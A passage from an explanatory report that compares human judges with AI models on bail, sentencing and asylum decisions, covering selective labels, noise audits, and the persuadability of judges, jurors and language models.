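Marginal comparisons also ignore everyone who was not a close call. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull instead asked how differently judges treat white and Black defendants who have the same potential for misconduct. To answer this, they needed the share of each group that would offend if judges released everyone, which court records don't show. They estimated it by comparing how the offending rate among released defendants of each race differs between stricter and more lenient judges, then extending the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

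The invented figures below show why that number is enough.

| Out of 100 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 82 | 68 |
| Released and then offended | 10 | 12 |
| Would offend if everyone were released (estimated) | 20 | 30 |
| Release rate among those who would offend | 10/20 = 50% | 12/30 = 40% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 72/80 = 90% | 56/70 = 80% |

The raw gap in release rates is 14 points, but it is 10 points between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The other 4 points reflect the difference in risk.

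In the New York data, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to unequal treatment of defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges use race to predict risk.

The estimate depends on extending the trend correctly and on how well the courts record misconduct. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, some of the measured difference in risk comes from policing, and the true share due to unequal treatment is higher. This problem affects data on missed court dates less.

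Another method infers the unseen outcomes from a statistical model instead of from lenient judges. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) used it to study defendants for whom a risk tool had recommended release. Judges released an estimated 54.7% of the defendants in this group who would have stayed out of trouble. The estimate was 60.3% for white defendants, so it must have been lower for the others.

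### The Wisconsin field trial

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment in real bail hearings. This algorithm scores a defendant's risk from age and eight other facts, mostly about criminal history. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. Clerks calculated a score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year and found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or defendants' behaviour.

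The judge saw the score only in randomly chosen cases, so researchers can measure the change in errors despite selective labels. Two random groups should contain the same share of people who would not reoffend. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, cash bail for them must have dropped by the same amount. In Imai and colleagues' figures, the share of defendants who were released on a signature bond and did not reoffend was 52.4% without the score and 53.1% with it, so needless bail fell by 0.7 points. The share who were released and reoffended fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Total errors were therefore 1.7 points lower with the score, but the margin of error is about 7 points.

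*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, reached the same conclusion with more cases. It found that 28% of defendants committed new crimes when the score was available and 27% when it was not. But the score changed some decisions. Among people with the second-highest risk score for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the court saw the score, compared with 58% when it did not.

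### The score on its own

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used the same interim data to estimate what would have happened if the score had replaced the judge. Because the score never decided a case alone, they could calculate only a range of possible results.

A rough calculation shows how the range arises. Among the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the score, there were 195 where the score recommended bail and the judge released the defendant, and 89 where the score recommended release and the judge imposed bail. About 30% of all the people the judge released in the 943 cases reoffended. If the same was true of the 195, then 59 reoffended and 136 did not, so the score would have imposed needless bail on 136 people. Nobody knows how the 89 would have behaved without bail. At one extreme, if bail was needless for all of them,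 the score would still have produced 47 more needless bail decisions than the judge.

Total errors are less clear. If none of the 89 would have reoffended, the score makes 136 errors in these disputed cases and the judge makes 59 + 89 = 148. If all of them would have, the score makes 225 and the judge 59. The score could therefore be slightly better than the judge or much worse. D'Amour gives the width of this range as

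(1 + ℓ) × P(judge imposes bail, algorithm would release),

where ℓ is the harm of a needless bail decision relative to that of releasing someone who reoffends. With ℓ = 1, the width here is 2 × 89/943, or 19 percentage points. A larger trial would not narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from missing outcomes, not from chance.

The full analysis showed the same pattern. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score alone would clearly have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. For new crimes, the score's total error rate was clearly higher only among non-white defendants. In a 2024 draft, they reported that it was also clearly higher for missed court dates and for violent crime. Judging by new crimes, the data suggested that the judge did better if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. Below that ratio, the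 data did not show which did better.

They also tried Llama 3, a language model from Meta that is now old, and it imposed more needless bail than the judge in every group of defendants. It received only the facts used for the score, whereas the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the defendant's work and family. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a current model would do with the whole file.

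The researchers present these results as an illustration of their method, since the results cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial. The definition of an error is also a problem, because bail counts as correct for anyone who would have reoffended on a signature bond, even if he reoffends on bail too. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, most of the bail decisions that count as correct did not prevent any misbehavior.

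### Why New York and Wisconsin differ

The New York studies suggest that an algorithm could improve on judges, while the Wisconsin trial suggests that an algorithm would do worse than judges. Both findings can be right because the studies compared different things.

| | Kleinberg and colleagues | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Machine-learning model built for the study | Published score based on nine facts |
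| Decision | Release or jail | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Main outcome | Missing court | New crime |
| Unseen outcomes | Estimated from similar defendants | Left unknown, giving a range |
| Severity | Compared at equal rates of jailing or crime | Algorithm harsher than the judge |

The last row shows that the Wisconsin judge, without seeing the score, imposed cash bail in 25% of cases, while the score recommended it in 36%. Almost any decision-maker who imposes bail that much more often will also impose it needlessly more often. With a higher cut-off for the same score, the county would have had fewer needless bail recommendations but more cases where bail was needed and not recommended. Part of the score's poor result therefore reflects a choice about severity rather than poor prediction.

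The score also predicted poorly. Griffin and colleagues found surprisingly similar rates of missed court dates among people with low and high scores. Tools of this type are usually mediocre. In a review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, six pretrial tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to misbehave scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, so random guessing would give 0.5. Even laypeople have sometimes matched such tools in laboratory tests.

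Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons between judges and algorithms have produced mixed results, which may reflect the particular tool as much as the judges. A court considering a new AI system therefore can't assume from these comparisons that either the system or its judges will err less. It could run the system on its own past cases, compare it with its judges at the same release rate, and report how much of the result depends on people the judges jailed.

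### Decisions without a later outcome

Even in bail, researchers can use outcomes to test a judge's predictions only across many cases. Releasing a defendant with a 10% risk of missing court may have been the right decision even if he then misses it.

For most legal decisions, no later event can show whether the decision was right. In sentencing, for example, reoffending is only one consideration. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a tentative simulation of a Virginia tool that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. In the simulation, following the tool in every case led to shorter sentences, fewer people in prison and slightly more reoffending. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the sentences were meant to achieve.

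In asylum cases, the judge must predict whether the applicant would face persecution at home. But courts rarely learn what happens to people after deportation, and applicants who are allowed to stay never face that danger. Interpreting a statute or setting damages involves no prediction. For all these decisions, court records can show whether judges agree with each other, but not whether the judge or the AI was right.

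## How inconsistent are judges, and how can an AI's inconsistency be compared with theirs?

Researchers can measure how much judges disagree in sentencing and asylum cases, even though no later event proves those decisions right or wrong. But a single figure for noise combines several kinds of disagreement, and an AI system can have very little of one kind and a lot of another.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

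Level noise comes from some judges being harsher on average than others. Pattern noise comes from judges ranking or weighing particular cases differently, as when one judge is severe on fraud and another on burglary. Occasion noise comes from one judge deciding the same case differently at different times.

Suppose three judges each sentence the same three people to prison. The table gives the sentences in years.

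| Judge | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 14 | 8 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 10 | 6 |

Person 1's sentences are 2, 0 and 2 years away from their average, so their variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. The same calculation gives 0.67 for Person 2 and 8.67 for Person 3. The three variances average 4, and the square root of that average is the total noise, 2 years.

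To find the level noise, take the judges' own averages of 4, 6 and 8 years. They lie 2, 0 and 2 years from the overall average, which gives a variance of 2.67. The remaining 1.33 is pattern noise:

4 (total) = 2.67 (level) + 1.33 (pattern).

If the judges differed only in general harshness, C would add two years to everyone's average sentence and give 5, 7 and 12 years. Instead C gives 5, 5 and 14. Person 2 gets a shorter sentence from C, the harshest judge overall, than from B.

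The 1.33 also contains occasion noise, because each judge sentenced each person only once. Perhaps C always takes a grave view of Person 3's crime, or perhaps C was in a bad mood that day. To separate these explanations, the judges could sentence the same people again, either months later or with the names and details disguised, so that they don't remember their first answers. Half the average squared difference between a judge's two answers estimates the occasion variance. If the two answers always differed by one year, the occasion variance would be 0.5. In a large audit with the same totals, that would leave about 0.83 for stable disagreements between judges about particular cases.

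### The 1981 audit of US federal judges

In 1979, interviewers visited 264 active federal district judges and gave them 16 cards. Each card used seven facts, such as age, criminal record and the amount of money involved, to describe an offender guilty of bank robbery or fraud. The judges could choose any combination of prison, supervision and fine, and had to give the sentence that the offender should actually serve. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analysed the answers of 208 judges.

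In a survey that asked judges to sentence defendants in 16 cases, the average prison term was seven years. Next Big Idea Club's summary of *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, puts the typical difference between two randomly chosen judges at 3.5 years. According to a University of Chicago podcast, the judges unanimously chose prison in only three of the cases. In one case the average term was 8.5 years and the longest was life. A smaller survey from 1977 found a similar spread, with 47 judges giving sentences for the same burglary that ranged from 30 days to five years, according to a passage from *Noise* quoted in Econlib's review.

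Clancy and colleagues divided the variation in the answers into parts.

| Part of the sentence | Facts of the case | Judges' general severity | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison time | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Supervised time | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The middle column is level noise. The last column is mostly pattern noise, with some occasion noise. For prison time, 22.8 of the 34 points came from judges giving different weight to individual facts, and half of that was disagreement about how much worse bank robbery is than fraud. Clancy and colleagues attribute some of the other 11.2 points to combinations of facts that affect all judges alike, such as a guilty plea helping accomplices more than ringleaders. Noise therefore made up between 44% and 55% of the variation in prison time, depending on how much of those 11.2 points was noise.

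These percentages would be misleading in a comparison with an AI because they depend on how varied the cases are, so it is safer to compare noise in years. The cards used extremes, such as amounts under $1,000 or over $100,000, which increased the share that the facts explained. If all 16 offenders had been similar bank robbers, the judges' share would have been much larger even if they had disagreed by the same number of years.

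Some of the disagreement was about the purpose of punishment. Interviewers asked each judge for their main goal in four of the 16 cases, and a majority of those asked named the same goal in only three of the 16. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to give longer terms than judges who hoped to rehabilitate him. A judge might defend either goal, but the sentence still depended on who heard the case.

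Clancy and colleagues did not ask any judge to decide a case twice, so their audit could not separate occasion noise from lasting differences between judges. The spread they measured already included occasion noise, because a judge's passing mood affects even a single answer. Their belief that they understated the true disparity by not repeating cases is therefore only partly right.

A more serious weakness is that each card gave only seven facts, far fewer than a real file contains. Judges may have filled the gaps with different assumptions, which would make them look less consistent than they are at work. Clancy and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who decide sentences and parole rely on only about five factors anyway, but they treat their own figures as indicators rather than precise measures of disparity in court.

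### A judicial exam in Poland

Inattention could also increase the noise in such surveys. Andrzej Uhl, a doctoral student at Cambridge, calls answers to invented cases "cheap talk", because busy judges can say anything without consequences for themselves or a defendant. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, he found better data in an exam that Poland had held for decades.

In *Noise in judicial decision‐making*, Uhl and Pickett (2025) analysed the work of 232 exam candidates who had 390 minutes to sentence the same defendant. Each candidate read the same court file of over 100 pages, wrote a judgment and justified it at length. The exam is for people early in a judicial career, and its results affect their prospects.

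They still disagreed widely. A suspended prison sentence was the choice of 54%, while 30% chose community service, 9% chose immediate prison and 5% chose a fine. If two candidates were picked at random, the chance that they would choose different types of punishment is about

1 − (0.54² + 0.30² + 0.09² + 0.05²) = 61%.

Candidates who agreed on the type of punishment often disagreed on the amount. Prison terms ranged from a few months to several years, and the largest fines were many times the smallest. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the candidates had more than six hours and their careers depended on the result. The exam therefore makes it harder to blame the disagreement in the earlier surveys on short cases and bored judges.

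The candidates' inexperience makes the size of the noise less certain. Serving judges see what their colleagues impose and what appeal courts overturn, so they may have learned to stay closer to the local norm. If so, the exam overstates the noise in Polish courts. But it could also understate the noise, because candidates have a reason to avoid unusual sentences, which might displease the examiners, and because they have more similar training and experience than a whole judiciary. An exam for beginners would not show any difference linked to judges' age, such as the one in Norway, where Lighthouse Reports' *Norway’s criminal justice system is regularly hailed as a model* found that each additional year of a judge's age went with 1.7 more days in prison, or 51 days between a judge of 35 and one of 65.

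Each candidate sentenced the same defendant once, so the exam measures only total noise. It cannot distinguish whether a candidate who chose immediate prison is harsh in general, took a strong view of this defendant, or might have chosen differently the following week. But the exam materials are unusually good for a comparison, since an AI system could read the same file and write the same kind of judgment.

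### Grant rates and average sentences

Court records avoid the artificiality of cards and exams, but two judges rarely decide the same case, and statistical adjustment does not fully solve this. Lighthouse Reports controlled for the offences and for recorded aggravating and mitigating facts, but warns that the verdicts contain differences that are difficult to turn into data. An analyst who treated all the unexplained variation in sentences as noise would therefore count some differences between crimes as inconsistency.

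Where courts assign cases quasi-randomly, researchers can compare judges' averages instead. Anderson, Kling and Stith did this for US federal judges. Before the Federal Sentencing Guidelines took effect, two typical judges differed by 17%, or 4.9 months, in their average prison sentence. In the early years of the guidelines, the difference fell to 11%, or 3.9 months.

These differences are much smaller than the 3.5 years in the 1981 audit, partly because averages show only level noise. The 3.5-year gap was half the average sentence, and level noise made up 21 of the 55 points of variation that judges could have caused. Level noise alone would produce a gap of about √(21/55) × 50% = 31% of the average sentence, compared with the 17% that Anderson and colleagues found in real cases. So using cards may have made level noise look nearly twice as large as it is in real cases, although the crimes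 and the years were different. Plea bargains and official recommendations may also have brought sentences in real cases closer together.

Asylum decisions show far larger gaps. TRAC, a nonpartisan American research project, publishes the grant rate of each immigration judge. In TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), the rates within the San Francisco court ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% over about six years. In New York City they ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%. TRAC also reports a wide gap in 2007, when one New York judge denied 91.6% of claims while others denied as few as 9.5%.

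If the two San Francisco judges had received identical cases, they would have disagreed on at least 92% of them. But that figure describes the two most extreme judges in a large court, and a typical pair would be much closer. Their caseloads may also have differed. TRAC's co-director, Susan Long, told WNYC that each judge is supposed to get the same random mix of asylum cases. Yet TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) lists other influences on a judge's rate, including the types of cases on the docket, whether applicants are detained and current immigration policy. A judge who hears mostly detained applicants could have a low grant rate without being unusually strict.

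Judges can also appear to differ because they decided cases at different times. A judge who decided most of her cases in 2021 worked under different policies from one who started in 2025. TRAC looked at 130 judges who served throughout the 2021–2026 financial years, and three-quarters of them denied a larger share of claims at the end than at the beginning. Among those whose denial rates rose, the average increase was 33 percentage points. Over the last two of those years, 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs, equivalent to 38% of the judges serving before. A baseline from the six-year averages would therefore not describe the current court.

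In June 2026, immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases. When judges deny nearly every claim, they rarely disagree, even if they decide at random. If each judge granted a random 5.5% of claims, two judges would reach different results in only 2 × 0.055 × 0.945 = 10% of cases, compared with 50% if each granted a random half. A drop in disagreement that comes from a lower grant rate is therefore not evidence that judges have become more careful, since judges who denied every claim would never disagree.

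Two judges with equal grant rates can also disagree on every case. For example, suppose half the applicants come from one country and half from another. If one judge grants every claim from the first country and none from the second, and a colleague does the reverse, both grant 50% of claims, so their level noise is zero.

### Panels that vote on the same case

Appeal courts can show such disagreements because several judges decide the same real case. If level noise were the only kind of noise, a strict judge would never vote for leniency while a more lenient colleague on the panel voted for severity. The economist Henrik Sigstad tested this in BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?*, using more than 2,900 cases from five court settings in Norway, Brazil and the United States, including the US Supreme Court. He reports that the votes broke the expected order in up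 to 50% of the cases where judges disagreed.

If a panel of three splits two to one and chance alone decides who dissents, the votes would break the order of strictness two-thirds of the time, because only one of the three possible dissenters fits that order. A rate of 50% on such a panel would mean that judges' general strictness somewhat influences their votes, but that much of their disagreement depends on the case.

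The votes can't show whether that disagreement is pattern noise or occasion noise, since a panel votes on a case only once. They probably also understate both, because judges on a panel talk before they vote, and one who has doubts may go along with the others. Unanimous cases do not count towards the 50%.

Sigstad's result also matters for the bail research, some of which assumes that a lenient judge releases everyone whom a strict judge would release. The assumption often fails in individual cases, but Sigstad found that the failures mostly cancel out and cause little error in the standard estimates of what happens to defendants. A defendant can still fare worse before a generally lenient judge who particularly dislikes his offence than before a stricter one.

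### Where an AI's inconsistency comes from

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it chooses each word partly at random. Running the prompt repeatedly, with no memory carried over between runs, is like having a judge decide the same case more than once. Runs cost little, so researchers can measure a model's occasion noise (how much its answers to the same case vary) much more precisely than any judge's.

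An AI model's inconsistency is not always small. On Suttle and Lillis's hard appeals, models gave their most common answer between 71% and 97% of the time. Two runs on the same appeal could therefore disagree up to 41% of the time (2 × 0.71 × 0.29) for a model at the bottom of that range, and at most 6% of the time for a model at the top. Nobody has asked the real judges to decide those appeals again, so there is no human figure for comparison.

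A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and so how consistent its answers are. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) found that changing it can also affect how fair a model's legal decisions are. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, and its answers become nearly identical. This can hide indecision. A model with a 51% probability of choosing release will release the defendant in every run at that setting, and a trivial change in the wording of the file might make it jail him in every run.

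Researchers therefore also need to reword the prompt without changing its meaning. They can treat each wording as another judge in the worked example, with its own row. Level noise occurs when one wording produces longer sentences for every defendant, and pattern noise when it lengthens some defendants' sentences and shortens others'. Running each wording several times lets researchers separate both from occasion noise.

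Different models, and different versions of the same model, can also have their own rows. Harvard Law School describes a test in which Carissa Chen, a doctoral student in economics, asked 16 commercial models 100 questions of legal interpretation in more than 800,000 queries. Answers to the same question changed over time and when she added irrelevant remarks, such as telling a model that red is the best colour before asking whether a tomato is a vegetable.

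The asylum judges' denial rates show that people's legal decisions can shift considerably over a few years, even if, as Chen argued, a person, unlike a model, would probably answer the tomato question the same way six months later. But an update to a widely used model can change decisions in every court that uses it on the same day, and a court that gets its model from an outside company may not have chosen the date.

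Other researchers have found models to be quite stable. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study by Oren Gazal Ayal, Shai Farber and Zohar Elyoseph, asked models to predict the sentences in real criminal cases. The answers were highly consistent, both across runs of the same model and between models, and correlated strongly with the courts' sentences. Predicting a sentence from a set of facts may leave less room for variation than deciding a hard appeal or a disputed point of language.

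How a court would use the system determines which of these sources of variation belong in a comparison. If a ministry fixes the model, version and prompt, only run-to-run variation remains until the next update. If judges may put their own questions to any chatbot they like, all the sources count, and the judges' own disagreements add further variation.

### One model in every courtroom

A single fixed model would remove level and pattern noise between judges, because every defendant would face the same decision-maker. This would make treatment more equal, but not necessarily more accurate. For instance, suppose that the average sentences of 3, 5 and 10 years in the worked example happen to be correct, and that a ministry replaces all three judges with exact copies of one of them.

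| Who decides | Noise between courtrooms (years) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 | 4.00 |
| Copies of A | 0 | 4.67 |
| Copies of B | 0 | 0.67 |
| Copies of C | 0 | 6.67 |

Copies of B would be much more accurate than the original court, while copies of A or C would be less accurate. The average of the three possible errors is (4.67 + 0.67 + 6.67)/3 = 4, the same as the original court's error. If the ministry chose which judge to copy by lot, it would get perfect consistency but could expect no gain in accuracy. Differences between judges that used to count as noise would become bias in the whole system.

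An AI model raises the same problem. If it treats offenders with convictions abroad too harshly, for example, they will all receive longer sentences in every court. With human judges, some of these offenders would have come before a judge who disagreed, and the difference in sentences might have alerted lawyers or an appeal court to the problem. An appeal court that consulted the same model would probably repeat the mistake.

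Judgments with little random variation can still share the same errors. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. Their verdicts had less random variation than people's but showed the same psychological biases. Consulting several models would help only where their errors differ. The models' close agreement in the sentencing pilot could mean that they were all correct, or that they had learned the same mistakes from similar texts.

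A single model does have a practical advantage, because a court can find and correct one consistent error more easily than hundreds of different ones. But someone has to test for that error with cases designed to reveal it, since the model's consistent answers give no sign of it.

### Models against 123 retired judges

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. They prompted the models with the task alone, with worked examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. The sentences the models gave varied significantly less than the judges' did.

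Perry and colleagues also tried to measure accuracy. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, they used the judges' average as a substitute and scored models and judges by their distance from it. All the models came closer to the average than the judges did. They conclude that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than human judges.

The scoring method makes this result far too easy to achieve. Suppose the judges' sentences in a case are normally distributed, with an average of 8 years and a standard deviation of 3 years. The typical judge is then 3 × √(2/π), or about 2.4 years, from the average. A program that always answers "6 years", without reading the file, is only 2 years from the average and so scores better than the typical judge. Any fixed answer between about 5.6 and 10.4 years would also do so.

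The program scores better than the judges because the score treats the judges' average as correct. The judges as a group therefore have no bias by definition, and each judge's distance from the average is entirely noise. A program with no noise can have a substantial bias and still score better than they do.

The example shows that a model can be closer than the typical judge to the judges' average sentence and still be further from a plausible correct one, contrary to what Perry and colleagues argue when they call the average a conservative benchmark. If the correct sentence is 10 years, the program is 4 years off and the typical judge about 2.9. Even a correct sentence of 8.5 years reverses the ranking, since the program is then 2.5 years off and the typical judge slightly over 2.4. Retired judges could easily share an error of half a year, for example if sentences for rape have risen since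 they left the bench.

More cases would make the test harder to pass by luck. In the 1981 audit, judges gave bank robbers on average five and a half years more than fraudsters, so a program that gave the same sentence every time would have been far from the judges' average in many of the 16 cases. Two cases provide little evidence of whether a model distinguishes serious crimes from less serious ones as judges do. It would also help to report a model's bias (the gap between its average sentence and the judges' average) separately from its noise (the spread of its answers).

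The study's finding on consistency is sounder, but what it shows depends on the question being asked. The spread among 123 judges contains level, pattern and occasion noise, while the spread among repeated runs of one model contains only the counterpart of occasion noise. The comparison therefore can't show that a model is steadier than an individual judge, because no judge sentenced the same case twice. The comparison is still the right one for a defendant who wants to know how much his sentence depends on luck, since he would face either one judge drawn from many or one run of a model that the court had already chosen.

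In these two cases, the models' sentences depended less on luck than the retired judges' did, and no model was far harsher or more lenient than the judges as a group. But with a spread like the one in the example, a model could pass the same test while giving every defendant two years less than the average judge would.

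## How can the persuadability of judges and officials be measured?

A defendant's result may depend on how well the lawyer argues as well as on who decides the case. A noise audit can't measure the effect of the argument, because everyone in it decides from the same file. Measuring that effect takes an experiment that keeps the case the same and changes the argument or appeal.

### Proper and improper influence

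Being persuadable is only sometimes a flaw. A judge should respond to a binding precedent but not to a legally irrelevant sad story. A test needs at least three versions of each case to distinguish the two responses.

Chun and Elkins (2026) built such a test for language models in *The Paradox of Robustness*. In one of their files, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 applies to refinance a mortgage, and the lender's rules require 680. One version adds a vivid account of hardship and danger. Another adds a passage of about the same length on an unrelated topic, such as a botanical garden, to check whether extra text alone changes the answer. In the third version, the applicant's score is 700. The lender should refuse the first two applications and approve the third.

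The third version is needed to catch deciders who never change their minds. The invented approval rates below show why.

| | Unrelated passage | Emotional appeal | Better credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Official B | 5% | 25% | 95% |
| Official C | 5% | 5% | 5% |

B gives way to emotional appeals. The last column shows that C refuses nearly everyone whatever the file contains, although C looks as resistant as A in the other columns.

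Most advocacy is harder to sort than a credit score because skilled lawyers tend to have both better arguments and better prose. Researchers could separate the effects of the two by presenting the same arguments in good and bad prose, but they can rarely do that in studies of real courts.

### Wikipedia articles on Irish cases

Researchers can sometimes change what judges read without recruiting any judges. *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. Law students and lecturers wrote a Wikipedia article on each decision. The researchers paired decisions that had similar citation records and came from the same year and area of law, then published one randomly chosen article from each pair. They then counted how often judges cited the decisions up to the end of 2020.

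Publishing an article about a decision added 0.12 citations a month, a rise of 23%. This rise could be due to chance, since the p-value was 0.07 or 0.12 depending on the analysis. The evidence is much stronger for the High Court, which hears cases before any appeal. Its judges cited decisions with published articles about 66% more often, while judges in the two higher courts showed no detectable change. The High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the higher courts, so its judges may have had more reason to look for a quick summary. The wording of judgments also became more similar to the published articles than to the unpublished ones.

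Lawyers may have found the articles first and used the material in their briefs, which the researchers could not obtain. Thompson and colleagues suspect that judges or their assistants used Wikipedia directly, because High Court citations supporting the judge's conclusion rose by 0.017 a month, while citations to cases the judge distinguished rose by only 0.001. But supporting citations were already about seven times as common, so if Wikipedia had increased both kinds by the same proportion, citations to distinguished cases would have risen by only about 0.002, which is hard to tell apart from 0.001.

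The 66% measures a change in citations, not an error rate. About five-sixths of the extra High Court citations were neutral ones that described the legal background, and the researchers did not measure who won. A judge who finds a relevant precedent through Wikipedia may decide a case better. Still, it is worrying that random assignment influenced which precedents judges cited, and that anyone can edit the articles. The same experiment would work on an AI system that searches the web and would provide a well-matched comparison, though only for the choice of precedents.

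### Defence lawyers in Philadelphia

Courts sometimes assign lawyers at random, which lets researchers measure how much the lawyer affects the outcome. In Philadelphia, one in five murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer got a public defender, and the rest got a private lawyer appointed by the court. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) found that, compared with appointed private lawyers, public defenders reduced their clients' conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%.

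These are relative reductions. For example, if courts convicted 80 of every 100 clients of private lawyers, they would convict about 65 of every 100 clients of public defenders.

The effects are large, but they are poor evidence of a flaw in judges or jurors. Anderson and Heaton explain them partly by conflicts of interest, the isolation of the private lawyers, and low pay for lawyers, investigators and experts. A lawyer with an investigator can find a witness whom another lawyer would have missed, and a jury that acquits because of that witness is doing its job. Lawyers also negotiate guilty pleas, which can settle a case without a trial. The study therefore measures how much a defendant's fate depends on his lawyer, but it doesn't show how much of that is due to judges or jurors being too easily impressed.

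For the same reason, the Philadelphia results can't serve as a human baseline for Suttle and Lillis's tests, in which the stronger of two AI advocates won up to about 90% of trials. Those advocates argued from the same record and could not look for new witnesses.

### Economics courses and lobbying

Judges can also change their views outside the courtroom. The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu studied an intensive economics course that almost half of US federal judges attended between 1976 and 1999. After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulators more often and imposed longer criminal sentences. The study was not a randomised experiment, because the judges chose to attend, but places went to the first to apply and the economists compared the same judges before and after the course.

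Whether this shows a flaw depends on one's view of the course. Judges should keep learning, and some may have applied the law better afterwards. But a defendant who got a longer sentence because of a lecture had no chance to rebut it, as he could have rebutted a prosecutor's arguments.

Researchers have run randomized experiments on legislators, who are easier to approach. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to phone randomly chosen Michigan state legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials made themselves available more than three times as often when the office knew that the attendees were political donors.

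Listening to constituents is part of a legislator's job, so the 12-point effect is not a flaw. Favouring donors is harder to defend, although that experiment measured access, not votes. Neither result can be a baseline for judges or benefits officials, who would act improperly if they let phone calls from the public decide a case.

### Evidence that deciders should ignore

A clearer test is possible when the law requires judges or jurors to disregard something they have already heard, because any effect it still has is improper, at least legally.

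In 2005, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski published experiments on whether judges can disregard inadmissible information. The judges had difficulty ignoring a settlement demand, a confidential conversation between a client and a lawyer, and the sexual history of an alleged rape victim. This information affected their decisions even when they themselves had ruled it inadmissible. But they did disregard a confession that the police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer. Engel cites a 1994 experiment in which judges were not much better than jurors at disregarding potentially biasing information.

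There is far more research on mock jurors. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that inadmissible evidence reliably affected verdicts, and that telling jurors to ignore it did not effectively eliminate the effect. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, a study of ways to make such instructions work better, reports that appeal courts still rule that they protect defendants well enough.

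The size of the effect depends heavily on the evidence. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, tested 1,432 Americans online, most of them on a deliberately ambiguous case about $5,200 missing from an employer's safe. Some participants also heard an illegal wiretap recording in which the defendant admitted the theft. The table converts the published odds into percentages.

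| What participants heard | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| No inadmissible evidence | 56% |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% |
| Wiretap, told to disregard it | 82% |
| Wiretap, told why the law excludes it | 83% |
| Wiretap, told that ignoring it is hard and takes effort | 75% |
| Wiretap, offered $0.50 to match the majority verdict of people who had not heard it | 75% |

Every instruction helped, but none brought the rate back to 56%. Explaining the reason for the rule worked no better than simply stating it.

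Engel and colleagues had planned to study the defendant's criminal record, which American courts usually keep from jurors. They expected a strong bias and tried five versions, some with a police officer as the witness and some with a previous theft at the same workplace. Guilty verdicts ranged from 47% to 61%, and none differed significantly from the original 56%. In the same theft case, participants therefore showed either a 38-point bias or no clear bias, depending on what they had heard.

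A juror who uses a wiretapped confession also makes a different kind of mistake from one who is swayed by a sad story. The confession is strong evidence that the defendant took the money, so jurors who rely on it may be more likely to reach the factually correct verdict, even though they break a rule that protects privacy. A sad story is usually irrelevant to whether he took the money.

### Cohen's h and "100 times smaller"

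Chun and Elkins say that emotional appeals affect language models roughly 100 times less than they affect people. Their comparison uses Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂).

If the approval rate starts at 50%, an h of 0.3 means a rise to about 65%, and an h of 0.8 means a rise to about 86%. The formula gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, so if the rate starts at 5%, an h of 0.3 means a rise to only about 13%.

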